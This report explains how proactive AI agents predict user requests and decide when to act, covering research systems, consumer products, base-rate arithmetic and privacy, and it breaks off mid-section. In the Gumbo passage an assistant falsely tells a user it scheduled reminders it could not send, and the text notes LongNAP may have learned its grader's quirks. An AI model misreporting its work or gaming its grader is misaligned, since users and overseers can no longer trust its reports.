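# Acting on anticipated requests: how AI agents predict what people will ask for, and when they should act first

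## What it means to act ahead of a request

Most AI assistants start work when someone tells them to. A proactive agent also starts work without an instruction or preset rule when it estimates that its user needs the work or will soon ask for it. An "agent" here is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that can search files, read mail, run code or fill in a form as well as reply. Researchers have worked on proactive agents since the early 1990s, and OpenAI and Meta released versions to the general public in 2025 and 2026.

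A user might ask an agent for a summary of last week's sales on most Monday mornings. The agent can read the sales database and remembers the earlier requests, so it could have the summary ready before the user asks. It would then be acting on an *anticipated request*, which is an instruction the agent expects from its user but has not received. If the agent waits, the user loses a few minutes every week, and if they forget to ask one Monday, they go into the sales meeting without the numbers. If the agent acts first, it may do the work while the user is on holiday, interrupt a phone call to announce the summary, or email a half-checked draft to the whole sales team.

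Some needs never become requests. A user who hasn't noticed that two meetings overlap won't ask anyone to fix it. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) includes such needs in its broad definition of proactivity, which is anticipatory behaviour meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". Anticipated requests are easier to study, because the agent can check whether a predicted request arrives but has no similar record of a need the user never voices.

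### Where the boundary runs

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, draw the line more tightly. For them an agent's action is proactive if it meets four conditions:

- The agent introduces something that the current instruction or rule did not already contain. This can be an opportunity to help, a time to start, a subgoal, a search for information, or a commitment to act on the outside world.
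- It had a real alternative, such as staying silent.
- It chose on the basis of beliefs about what the user wants and what would follow.
- Its objective includes a benefit that the user would endorse, or that serves a task they share.

The last condition would presumably exclude a shopping assistant that interrupts people with whatever earns its maker a commission.

An assistant that acts on a preset timer is not being proactive. If the user schedules a sales summary for eight o'clock every Monday, the assistant sends it each week without a new request, but the user has already decided when it should act. The same is true of rules triggered by an event. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT users have since 29 September 2026 been able to have an automation start whenever something changes in a connected app, for example to prepare a summary when new information arrives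 in a channel. Here too, the user decided that new information should produce a summary. An agent that noticed the user wanted the sales summary every Monday and prepared it without any rule would be proactive, even if it produced the same document at the same minute, so the output alone can't show whether an agent was proactive.

An agent is also not being proactive when it chooses how to carry out an explicit request. If the user asks for the summary and the agent picks a table over a chart, it is filling in details of work the user already requested. The case is less clear when the agent adds an unrequested paragraph about a region where sales are collapsing. Tang and colleagues note that research on task-oriented dialogue treats relevant but unrequested information as proactive, and the paragraph could qualify under their own first condition if the agent went looking for the problem.

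Initiative and autonomy are therefore different properties, though product announcements tend to conflate them. An agent that works alone for six hours on an assigned job is highly autonomous but need not be proactive, and one that can only point out a double booking is proactive despite having hardly any autonomy. Being proactive also doesn't require long-term memory, elaborate planning or constant sensing. These improve the agent's guesses or its work, but an agent with no memory could still see an error message on the screen and offer a fix.

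Tang and colleagues count only some clarifying questions as proactive. For example, a user might type "the usual summary, please" a week after the company has split its sales into two divisions. The agent could report on both, guess at one, or ask. They count the question as proactive if the agent weighs those options and the answer will change what it does next. They don't count a question that the system's rules require every time, such as "are you sure?" before each outgoing email.

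The two definitions agree on most cases but emphasise different things. Oh and colleagues sort proactive work by its trigger, which can be a request the user is in the middle of making, an outside event, or the agent's own periodic review. So an event may start proactive work, provided no rule already fixes how the agent should respond. In practice, the stricter definition is more useful for judging products, because applying it requires asking who chose the trigger.

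### How far to go, and how far ahead

After the agent predicts the Monday request, it must decide how much to do about it. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels of this *intervention depth*.

- **Prepare.** The agent gathers or organises material without showing it or changing anything. It runs the sales query overnight and keeps the draft to itself; if the user never asks, they never see it.
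- **Suggest.** The agent presents its work for review. At ten to nine it shows the draft and offers to send it to the team.
- **Execute.** The agent acts without further confirmation. The summary is in everyone's inbox before the user has opened theirs.

The right depth can differ between tasks for the same person. In one of their examples, a developer lets an agent edit test code freely but wants to review every change to the application itself. If the developer starts checking the test edits too after a run of mistakes, that is some evidence that the developer trusts the agent less.

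Tang and colleagues divide the same range of behavior into four modes: silent, ask, assist and act. Assisting corresponds roughly to suggesting, and acting to executing. Private preparation doesn't clearly fit any of the four, because the user sees nothing but the agent invokes tools and uses resources, which they class as acting. That is a reason to prefer the three depths used here, with asking as a separate option, since much of the useful work agents can do ahead of a request is private preparation.

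The *anticipation horizon* is how far ahead of the expected request the agent acts. It runs from under a second to days, and Oh and colleagues divide it into help needed now, later in the same working session, and after the session has ended. At the short end is a feature that OpenAI released in October 2026 for Codex, its coding agent. After Codex replies, the message box may show a prediction of the user's next message. Pressing Tab accepts the text, but the user still has to send it. In the middle of the range, an agent might find a customer's contract while the user is still on the phone with that customer. At the long end, it might write the Monday summary on Sunday night.

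A long horizon lets the agent use *idle time*, the time between a user's requests, when it can compute without competing with the user's work. Oh and colleagues emphasize this because it can make a language model more helpful without making it more capable. But more can change before the request is due. For example, someone may correct a sales figure or move the Monday meeting to Tuesday.

### Probability and expected value

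Work on when to act first often uses the *request probability*, which is the agent's estimate, given the time and the context, that the user wants a particular thing done. *Context* is everything relevant that the agent can observe, including the screen, calendar, messages, location and past requests. If the user asked for a summary on eight of the last ten Mondays, 0.8 is a reasonable first estimate for this Monday. If the calendar shows that they are on holiday this week, the estimate should drop, perhaps to 0.05.

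The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a finished draft saves the user ten minutes when they want it and takes one minute to dismiss when they don't. On an ordinary Monday, offering it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 minutes. In the holiday week it is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1, or about minus half a minute, so the agent should leave the user alone. Suppose also that emailing the draft to the whole team saves twelve minutes when the user wanted that and leads to an hour of corrections and apologies when they didn't. On the same ordinary Monday, with the same prediction, this deeper action is worth 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 60 = −2.4 minutes, so the agent shouldn't take it.

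Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research turned comparisons of this kind into a decision rule in 1999. But a favourable result doesn't give the agent permission to act, so Tang and colleagues keep a verifiable record of what the user has authorised, separate from the agent's guesses about what the user would like.

### From Lumiere to language models

By then, Horvitz had spent several years on the problem. Microsoft Research started its Lumiere project in 1993 to infer from people's actions in programs such as Excel whether they needed help and with what. Lumiere used Bayesian networks, which update the probability of each possible explanation as evidence comes in. The evidence included pauses, wandering through menus, and the words a person typed into the help box.

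Lumiere's best-known descendant is the Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that Microsoft shipped with Office 97. Microsoft used only part of the research, relying on simple rules instead of the full probabilistic model of the user to choose when the character appeared. The product also kept no lasting profile of what a person already knew, so someone who had written a hundred letters could still get an offer of help with the next one. Many users hated it. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. Its failure seems to be stronger evidence against simple triggers than against anticipation in general, though people often cite it as proof that software shouldn't volunteer help.

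Research laboratories continued to work on office assistants. In *Proactivity in an Intentionally Helpful Personal Assistive Agent*, Myers and Yorke-Smith (2007) wanted agents that help people manage their tasks to also anticipate "user needs, opportunities and problems" and deal with them on their own initiative. Their position paper offered initial thoughts and a list of technical challenges, but no experiment. The definition that Oh and colleagues adopted nineteen years later contains the same three nouns.

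Those systems lacked a general ability to do the work they guessed a user wanted. Lumiere could infer that someone was struggling with a chart and offer a help topic. A language model with tools can make the chart and write the memo around it, using instructions or files that no programmer foresaw. A correct guess is therefore more valuable, but a wrong one can do more damage because the agent can send mail and spend money. Even so, Tang and colleagues observe that most language-model agents still start from an explicit instruction.

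### What consumer assistants did unasked by late 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse, its early attempt at a proactive consumer product, to Pro subscribers in September 2025. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), ChatGPT went through the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback each night, researched whatever seemed relevant, and delivered the results the next morning as a set of cards. If users connected Gmail and Google Calendar, it might also draft a meeting agenda or suggest restaurants for an upcoming trip. Pulse could only prepare material and make suggestions. OpenAI warned that it might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. The company also reported that many of the students who tested Pulse only began to find it useful once they told it what they wanted to see, even though it was meant to save people from having to ask.

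OpenAI has since announced that it is retiring Pulse. Its *ChatGPT Pulse* help page directs users to scheduled tasks instead, and recommends asking for daily suggestions based on their past chats and emails. Such a task is a hybrid by the definition above, because it runs on a timer the user sets, but ChatGPT chooses which errands and appointments to bring up. OpenAI mentions "strong engagement" with tasks inside Pulse but gives no figure.

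Its more ambitious product is dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented on 29 September 2026 as "always-on agents". A dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. It can work without a prompt in what OpenAI calls proactive research, but only within tight limits. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's help page, which says that during this research a dot can read sources the user has permitted and save private notes, but the research tools cannot directly message other people, change content through plugins or control a browser. Users can write custom rules that give a dot more or less freedom elsewhere, but those rules can't lift this restriction. In this report's terms, the tools let a dot go no further than "prepare" during proactive research. Any action it then takes on its findings goes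 through the usual checks.

Next, an agent can suggest an action. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices the drop, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Purchases need the user's approval every time. By December 2026, dots were available worldwide on ChatGPT's Plus plan and several more expensive plans. Since late October, dots have also been able to text some American subscribers first when they have an update that may be relevant.

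Meta's agent, Muse, came out in September 2026, shortly before dots, and works similarly. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it makes suggestions unprompted and can use details a person has mentioned only once. It can also turn a recipe video someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. It checks with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and a separate program on the same machine must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta also advertises that Muse "advances the work on its own" once a person has shared a goal, though much of that is autonomy within a task the person has already assigned.

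Google moved more cautiously, even though it already holds many people's mail and calendars. CC, an experiment that Google Labs opened in December 2025, emails users a morning briefing drawn from their Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Android Authority's *Here's your first look at Google's upcoming 'Proactive Assistance' feature for Gemini* describes an unreleased feature that a reporter found in Google's Android app and switched on in 2026. It takes in the screen, notifications and whichever apps the user allows, processes them on the phone, and offers suggestions.

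These products act on the outside world unprompted much less often than they read and make suggestions unprompted. The clearest exception is Muse, which can complete "low-risk" tasks without the user's sign-off, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*, though some of those tasks will be steps in a job the user has already assigned. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026), a column by an investor who had been testing both Muse and dots, describes much the same division. The assistants watch the inbox and calendar, nudge the user, and sometimes propose an action, but they normally need permission to carry it out. Siegler adds that many early adopters already let their agents handle certain tasks automatically. OpenAI's December update made dots less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, though they still check before "important actions".

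## Predicting what the user will ask for from the context

Most current systems predict what a user wants in four steps. They collect signals, compress them into a short description of the user's situation, generate candidate needs, and assign a probability to each. On a Monday morning, the signals might be a calendar entry for the sales meeting and an open sales dashboard. The system might describe the situation as "getting ready for the sales meeting", then assign a probability of 0.8 to the user wanting the usual sales summary and 0.2 to the user wanting a chart of one region with weak sales.

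*Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys agents that follow people's activity in the background instead of conversing with them. These agents can infer different things from audio, text and video. Audio carries pauses and changes of tone that may indicate confusion, though most systems transcribe speech before passing it to a language model. Text has no transcription errors and usually comes with the surrounding document. Video shows what people do with their hands, so an agent can tell, for example, which step of a recipe a cook has reached.

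### Turning screenshots into statements about a person

A general user model, or GUM, is a collection of plain-English statements about one person, each with a confidence score. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that learns mainly from screenshots. When the user types or clicks, the software captures the screen, and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes what changed and what the user did. A language model then explains what this activity suggests about the user and condenses the explanation into a statement.

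The same model rates its confidence in the statement from 1 to 10, which the software converts to a scale from 0 to 1. If a wedding invitation is on the screen, "the user is invited to a friend's wedding" gets 1.0, while "the user needs to buy or rent a suit" gets 0.4 because it is a guess. Each statement also has a score for how quickly it goes out of date, since someone may spend an afternoon debugging a memory leak but years as a PhD student.

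The GUM then reconciles new statements with old ones. A keyword search finds related statements, favouring recent ones and avoiding near-duplicates, and a language model labels each as identical, similar or unrelated. Another prompt has a language model revise the old statement to reflect the new evidence. In one example, a GUM contains the statement, with a confidence of 6, that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then records the user sending such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised statement is that the user is "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10, which seems a large increase for one new observation.

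Shaikh and colleagues tested the method by having 18 people each feed 200 of their own emails into a GUM and judge a sample of the resulting statements. The participants marked 76% as correct. Simpler versions that couldn't look up or revise earlier statements scored 73% to 74%, so these abilities made little difference to accuracy. They did improve the confidence scores, which were evaluated using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true (1 or 0). The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version without retrieval (lower is better).

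That is less impressive than it sounds, because if 76% of statements are true, giving each one a probability of 0.76 yields a Brier score of about 0.18. In a later trial that used screenshots, the statements were 79% accurate but the Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time. Most of the error came from too little confidence. An underconfident agent will stay quiet when it should help, which is probably better than acting when it shouldn't, but its probabilities need correcting before they are used to calculate expected value.

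The later trial tested Gumbo, an assistant built on the GUM. Whenever a new statement appears, Gumbo retrieves related ones and prompts a language model to make five concrete suggestions and estimate how likely the user is to find each one valuable. Five people used it for five days, and on the first day it only observed. They rated 25% of its suggestions as strong or excellent. One participant got a moving plan that accounted for the budget, the roommate and the move-in date, although half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English.

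The poorer suggestions often concerned something the participant was already doing or had finished, so they didn't help even though Gumbo had guessed the need correctly. In another 21% of cases, participants thought the suggestion was on track but Gumbo failed to carry it out. It told one person that it had scheduled reminders when it couldn't send any. These ratings are encouraging, but they are closer to anecdotes than measurements because all five participants knew the researchers or knew someone who did.

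### Learning from what the user does next

The GUM relies on what a general-purpose language model has already learned about people. LongNAP ("long-context next action predictor") instead learns from one person's own record by checking whether its predictions come true. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) had it predict the user's next eight actions from the last 16 and the accompanying screenshots. Each action, such as "opens Slack and goes to the research channel", covers about 15 seconds, so the model predicts roughly two minutes ahead.

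The data came from an existing archive of phone screenshots. The researchers chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day between 16 March and 12 April 2021. They produced 1.9 million screenshots over 1,837 hours of screen time. That was too many to label by hand, so the researchers used a vision-language model to turn the images into 359,219 described actions. The labels contain errors. In a comparison with human descriptions of three short computer sessions, the labelling method scored 0.70 out of 1 with access to keystrokes and clicks and 0.60 without. The phone screenshots had to be labelled without any record of taps or typing.

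LongNAP makes each prediction in two phases. Suppose a researcher has just opened critical reviews of a paper. In the first phase, the model reasons about what is happening ("the user may revise the paper") and uses that text to search its memory of past observations and its reasoning about them. The search might return notes that this user puts off writing, prefers Slack and delegates work to co-authors. In the second phase, the model revises its reasoning using those notes and predicts that the user will check the experiment dashboard, open Slack and message the co-authors about outstanding tasks.

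The training signal comes from what the user does next, which recorded data already contains. For each starting point, LongNAP makes four complete attempts, and another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares all four with the user's actual next actions and scores each from 0 to 1. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes the reasoning and predictions in the better attempts more likely. Because the score depends on the final prediction, it also trains the search queries, which shrink to a few keywords over time. LongNAP saves the reasoning from the best attempt in memory for later use. Training runs through the days in order, and the model can search only entries from before the moment it is predicting.

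The researchers trained a separate model for each person on the first two weeks, tuned it on the third and tested it on the fourth. LongNAP scored 0.38 on average. Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompted with relevant examples from the person's history, averaged 0.27, and the small open model underlying LongNAP reached 0.21 when trained only to copy the recorded actions. In a test on five of the users, removing the reasoning lowered LongNAP's score to 0.30, and removing the retrieval lowered it to 0.32. A single model trained on ten people and tested on five strangers beat the best alternative by only 13%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning one person's habits.

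The same model supplied both the training reward and the test score, so LongNAP may partly have learned the quirks of that model's scoring. Two of the researchers therefore compared outputs themselves, and preferred LongNAP's in 79% of the pairs that included it. Their comparison supports the result, though independent raters would have provided stronger evidence.

### What a 17% hit rate allows

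Shaikh and colleagues also counted predictions that scored at least 0.5, because an average similarity of 0.38 isn't enough to decide what an agent may do. At that level, the predicted and actual actions have the same core activity, but details and order may differ. One prediction, which scored 0.6, was that the user would open a dashboard and inspect training metrics. The user did look at the dashboard, but then switched to a terminal.

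By this standard, 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions were well aligned with what the user did. The researchers measured the model's confidence by sampling 20 predictions from the same starting point and checking how closely they agreed. In the 10% of cases where the predictions agreed most, the figure rose to only 25.9%.

LongNAP's predictions are far too unreliable for an agent to act on without approval. With the invented values from the opening section, emailing the sales summary to the whole team is worthwhile only if the probability that the user wants it is above 83%. Offering a finished draft is worthwhile above 9%, and LongNAP is accurate enough for that, but users wouldn't tolerate an offer every two minutes if most were wrong. The predictions are accurate enough for private preparation, if it takes few resources and the agent can throw the result away. For example, an agent might load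 a dashboard or find a document that the user will probably open next. It could also prepare for several possibilities at once. In 36.3% of cases, at least one of 20 sampled predictions was well aligned with what the user did, but an agent that prepared for all 20 would waste nearly all of that work.

These figures may understate how well a request like the Monday summary can be predicted. They average over everything people do on their phones, and a weekly habit is easier to predict than the next two minutes of browsing. Scores also varied by person, from 0.30 to 0.46, and one of the two highest belonged to someone who used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. The team also ran out of budget while some models were still improving.

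The more basic problem is that LongNAP predicts what people will do, and they often don't need help with it. If it correctly predicts that someone will scroll through Instagram, an agent has nothing useful to do. Helping may even be harmful. Shaikh and colleagues note that a habitual procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. LongNAP's reward doesn't account for this because it measures similarity to the user's behaviour, not whether the user benefits. This already matters in practice, because the researchers have released SleepWalk, a demonstration that passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent that can operate a computer.

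### Predicting the next message

Predicting a user's next message to an assistant is a narrower problem, and it avoids part of this difficulty because these messages are usually requests. The Codex feature described earlier, which fills the message box with a guess, depends on this kind of prediction.

In *LLM-Driven Preference Data Synthesis for Proactive Prediction of the Next User Utterance*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026) predict a user's next message by modeling the user's goals. They argue that models trained to imitate users learn too much surface detail. Such a model might learn to ask for apartments with a monthly rent of 1,320 to 1,380 dollars, a range specific to one past user. Their method, ProUtt, uses a language model to turn the conversation so far into a tree, with broad topics at the top and specifics such as length or style below. The model then proposes an addition to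 the tree, which either goes deeper into the current topic or opens a new one, before wording the message. After a sales summary, going deeper might produce "break it down by product", and opening a new topic might produce "draft an email to the team".

ProUtt uses these trees to make pairs of good and bad reasoning examples, then trains a smaller model to prefer the good ones. If a predicted message closely matches the one the user sent, the reasoning behind it becomes the good example, and the software makes the bad one by mixing in goals from at least two turns ahead. If the prediction misses, its reasoning becomes the bad example, and the software makes the good one by correcting it with the user's real next goal. Wang and colleagues report that an eight-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs did better on four sets of conversations than imitation-based user simulators and Qwen3-Max,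 a much larger commercial model. The method can't find needs that the user never expresses in a message, and it starts only once the user is already talking to an assistant.

### Detecting a need while it is happening

*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name for settings such as meetings and lectures, where the user can't easily stop to type. The system reads a running transcript. After each new piece, its detector, IntentFlow, chooses whether to stay silent, help at once using the recent conversation, or look up what it knows about the user before helping. Helping at once suits something like explaining a term the speaker has just used. After a lookup, the system can still stay silent if the retrieved memories don't support stepping in.

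PASK divides its memory by how quickly the detector needs it. A short profile of the user is always in the detector's prompt, the record of the current session stays in working memory, and everything older goes into a tree of past episodes. To save time, PASK searches only the branch it was already using for the current event, and it reorganises the tree after the session ends.

The benchmark for IntentFlow contains 3,936 turns from 100 sessions, and human annotators marked 41.9% of the turns as containing a need. IntentFlow gave acceptable help on 83.1% of those turns and stayed silent on 85.2% of the others, for an average of 84.2%. Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the other models, scored 83.3% and 78.3%. Gemini-3-Flash's score fell from 85.6% in the first four turns of a conversation to 70.8% in turns 57 to 60, while IntentFlow's fell from 86.1% to 81.8%. IntentFlow took about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds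 per turn, and Gemini-3-Flash took three to four.

Several models stayed silent when no help was needed but often failed to help properly when it was. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly stayed silent on 93.4% of the turns where the user needed no help, but helped properly on only 38.9% of the turns where the user did. So a high score for not interrupting may just mean that the model rarely does anything. IntentFlow had two advantages in this comparison. Xie and colleagues trained it partly on sessions from the same collection as the benchmark, and they compared it mainly with fast, cheap models instead of the strongest available.

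### Why most alarms can be false

The 41.9% matters because the *base rate*, the share of all moments at which the user needs any help, will usually be much lower for an agent that runs all day than in a benchmark. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the user needs help at only 20 out of 1,000 moments. A detector catches 18 of those 20 and wrongly fires on 5% of the other 980, or 49. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, about 27%, are right. The other 49 are *false triggers*, interventions at moments when the user wanted nothing.

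This detector is good by most standards, since it finds 90% of the needs and classifies about 95% of all moments correctly. But an agent that never acts would classify 98% correctly, so overall accuracy is a nearly worthless measure here. For half of its alarms to be right, the detector could raise false alarms in only 18 of the 980 moments when the user needs nothing, or less than 2%.

The same arithmetic applies to IntentFlow. On its benchmark, roughly 80% of its interventions would be justified. If its error rates stayed the same but the user needed help in only 2% of moments, it would help correctly about 17 times in 1,000 moments and interrupt wrongly about 145 times, so only about one intervention in ten would be justified. Real error rates would differ, since long stretches when nothing happens are presumably easier to recognise than the quiet turns in a busy meeting. Even so, a benchmark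 result applies to daily life only if needs arise about as often there as in the benchmark.

One remedy is to look for a need only when one is likely. If an agent checks only on ordinary Monday mornings whether the user needs the sales summary, the base rate rises from 2% to about 80%, and almost 99% of the alarms from the hypothetical detector above would be right.

### Using cheap signals to decide when to look harder

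Limiting when an agent checks for needs also saves power and computation. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for smart glasses that keeps its low-power sensors on all the time but by default takes a picture only every 60 seconds. It takes one every five seconds if the motion sensor indicates that the wearer is moving, or if they are near somewhere like a shop or a station. A vision-language model uses the pictures, along with sound, location and the wearer's stated preferences, to predict whether the wearer needs help. That prediction also controls the camera. If the wearer is browsing in a shop, the fast rate continues. If they are just walking down a street, the camera slows down again, and the same cue can't speed it up for 20 seconds.

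Twenty people recorded 92 hours of daily life in five cities to test ProAgent, then marked the periods when they would have accepted help. ProAgent's predictions were up to 27.7% more accurate than those of the comparison systems, and its false detection rate was up to 20.5% lower. A score that penalizes both missed and false alarms fell by 21.2% when the model's predictions no longer controlled the camera, and by 3.1% when the motion and location cues were removed.

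ProAgent still made errors when it recognised the place and the activity but didn't know the person's preferences. It offered price comparisons for everyday items to someone who wanted them only for expensive ones, and bus times at a stop the wearer rarely used. When Yang and colleagues let it learn preferences from spoken feedback, false detections fell by 5.8%. Battery life is also still a problem. ProAgent used an extra 12.1% of the glasses' battery per hour, and the prototype needed external power for long sessions.

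*LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. The system listens to a conversation and whispers one to three words into the user's ear, such as a name they are struggling to recall. A model with one billion parameters follows the transcript continuously and predicts at each pause whether the user needs help. An eight-billion-parameter model runs only when the smaller one predicts that they do, and it can still output nothing. This cuts processing time by at least 64% compared with running the large model throughout, and both models fit on an Apple laptop with 16 GB of memory.

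The small model's results illustrate the base-rate problem. On synthetic conversations, the model was about 93% accurate, but only about 75% of its alarms came at the right moment, or at least 90% if alarms one turn early or late count as correct. These figures imply that help was due at roughly one moment in eight, so a model that never raised an alarm would have been about 87% accurate.

Having a second model check each trigger can remove many false ones. In the invented example, suppose a larger model rejects 80% of the 49 false triggers and keeps 90% of the 18 correct ones. About 62% of the remaining triggers would then be correct, up from 27%. This assumes that the two models make different mistakes, which is optimistic when both read the same transcript. In 100 recorded practice interviews, LlamaPIE's small model triggered 222 times and its large model responded 101 times. A version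 whose large model hadn't learned to decline responded 180 times, and a language-model judge rated its responses only slightly lower, at 3.59 out of 5 against 3.68. The ability to decline therefore made LlamaPIE respond much less often, but it isn't clear that it mostly removed bad responses.

Chen and colleagues also tested LlamaPIE on 15 people who read a passage and then answered questions about it in conversation. They answered 37% of the questions correctly without help and 87% with LlamaPIE. With ChatGPT, which they had to consult themselves, they scored 89% but took 13 seconds to start answering instead of 5. This is good evidence that unprompted help can be faster than asking. We can't learn much from it about false triggers in ordinary conversation, because the experimenters deliberately included difficult questions.

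### The privacy cost of collecting context

All of these predictions improve with more context, but that context includes private messages, bank pages, health worries and other people's words. The GUM therefore has a filter based on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. Before storing anything, the software uses a language model to assess what kind of data it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether this user would want it passed on. For example, the filter should block a bank password that a user types if the GUM has inferred that they guard their login details.

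In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy preferences. One was surprised that the GUM had named their friends. Another found that it had treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests, so a stranger can change what the agent infers about its user by sending a message. In the Gumbo trial, the filter treated the fact that one participant had discussed some sensitive topics with others as permission to store them. The participant thought the standard should be stricter than their past behaviour implied. That seems right, because someone who tells a friend something hasn't agreed to let software record it.

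People's own caution doesn't protect them much either. One Gumbo participant told Shaikh and colleagues, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Another worried at first about what to say near the computer, but stopped caring after a day. Two of the five participants wanted to keep using Gumbo and came up with ways to give it more data.

The usual response to privacy concerns is to process everything on the user's own device. LlamaPIE shows that this can work for a narrow task, and Wang and colleagues cite privacy in fields such as healthcare and finance as a reason to train small models that institutions can run themselves. For broader prediction, local processing is still partly a goal. The GUM paper recommends local hosting, but in its studies the research team ran models with around 70 billion parameters on data-centre hardware it controlled. The LongNAP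 team trained its models on machines it managed, but sent the screenshots to Google's Gemini for labelling through a cloud service that its university had approved for health data. Smaller models will presumably allow more of this work to run on users' devices.

Agents can also collect less by waiting for the user to press a button before they start listening. Zhu and Callison-Burch cite an experiment in which such agents were active one-fifth as often as agents that listened all the time. But they miss whatever led up to the button press unless they keep a rolling recording of the last few minutes, which requires listening all the time.

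Local processing also doesn't help the other people in the room. Chen and colleagues assume that everyone in the conversation has agreed to LlamaPIE's listening. They note that 38 American states require only one party's consent to a recording, while the rest require everyone's. Yang and colleagues suggest the glasses could flash a light or make a sound when they are sensing. That would inform bystanders but wouldn't give them a way to refuse.

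## Predicting when the request will come

The systems described so far mostly infer a need from what the user is doing. Time is also evidence, and it changes the estimate even when the user does nothing.

Suppose an agent has records of 20 Mondays (the numbers are invented). The user asked for the sales summary by 9:15 on 12 of them, later in the morning on four, and never on the other four. At the start of the day, the probability of a request is 16 out of 20, or 80%. If the user hasn't asked by 9:15, only the eight Mondays without an early request are still relevant. The user asked later on four of those, so the probability drops to 50%.

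### The hazard rate

The *hazard rate* is the chance that a request arrives now, given that it hasn't come yet. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long it takes for something to happen, originally often a death or a machine failure. *Playtime Measurement with Survival Analysis* (2017) uses it for people who give up a video game. If time runs in steps and T is the step in which the event happens, the hazard at step t is

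h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

which is the share of the cases still waiting at step t in which the event happens during that step. The table splits the 20 Mondays into quarter-hours, with invented times that match the totals above.

| Period | Mondays still without a request | Requests in this period | Hazard | Probability that a request will still come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30–8:45 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 80% |
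| 8:45–9:00 | 18 | 4 | 22% | 78% |
| 9:00–9:15 | 14 | 6 | 43% | 71% |
| 9:15–9:30 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 9:30–9:45 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 9:45–10:00 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| After 10:00 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Until 9:15, the last two columns show the user becoming more likely to ask in the next quarter of an hour but less likely to ask at all. The agent needs the last column to judge whether the summary is worth preparing, and the hazard to judge how soon it has to be ready. If the agent waited for the hazard to peak at 9:00 before starting work, it would be too late for six of the 16 requests.

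These percentages are imprecise because the samples are small. The 50% comes from eight Mondays, and the zero in the last row from four. A standard 95% confidence interval around the 50% runs from roughly 20% to 80%. A common correction is to add two imaginary cases to each count, one with a request and one without, which turns zero out of four into one out of six, or 17%.

The records may also be incomplete. If the agent delivers the summary unasked at 9:00 on a 21st Monday, the user no longer has a reason to ask, so the agent can't find out whether they would have asked at 9:10 or not at all. Statisticians call this *censoring*. *A Recurrent Neural Network Survival Model* (2018), which predicts when people will return to a website, explains how censoring biases estimates. Averaging only over the people who came back makes the estimated return time too short. Including everyone else's waiting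 time so far still leaves it too short, because they haven't finished waiting. The Monday table can account for censoring by counting the 21st Monday only in the first two rows, where the agent observed that no request came.

Censoring is a bigger problem for a proactive agent than for a website, because the agent causes it. An agent that always delivers the summary at 8:25 gets no more evidence about when the user would have asked. If the user stops caring about the summary, the agent will learn this only from other signs, such as the user no longer opening the file.

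### What the calendar adds

Suppose the calendar shows that the user was on holiday on three of the four Mondays without a request. They then asked on 16 of 17 working Mondays, so the probability at the start of an ordinary working Monday is 94%. On five of those Mondays the user had not asked by 9:15, and on four of the five they asked later. If no request has come by 9:15, the probability is still 80%, compared with 50% for the agent without a calendar. Most of that agent's drop came from the possibility that the user was away, which the calendar rules out.

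Meeting times can matter as much. If the four late requests all came on days when the sales meeting started at 10:30 instead of 9:30, the agent should measure time backwards from the meeting. A user who hasn't asked by 9:15 may still ask if the meeting is at 10:30, but if it is at 9:30, the silence suggests that the user doesn't want the summary or has forgotten it. The hazard rate doesn't distinguish between these two reasons because it measures the chance of a request, not whether the user needs the summary, and a user who has forgotten may need it most.

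When a user hasn't asked for something, the agent can treat that as evidence only if the user had a chance to ask. If their train is late and their laptop is still closed at 9:15, the agent has learned almost nothing about whether they want the summary.

### The last few seconds

Just before someone makes a request, their gaze often predicts it better than their calendar does. *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration* (Huang, Andrist and colleagues, 2015) measured how much a person's gaze reveals about their next request. Pairs of strangers made sandwiches from a set of 23 toy ingredients. One person asked for 15 ingredients, one at a time, while the other put them on the bread, and then they swapped roles. Both wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers collected usable data on 276 requests.

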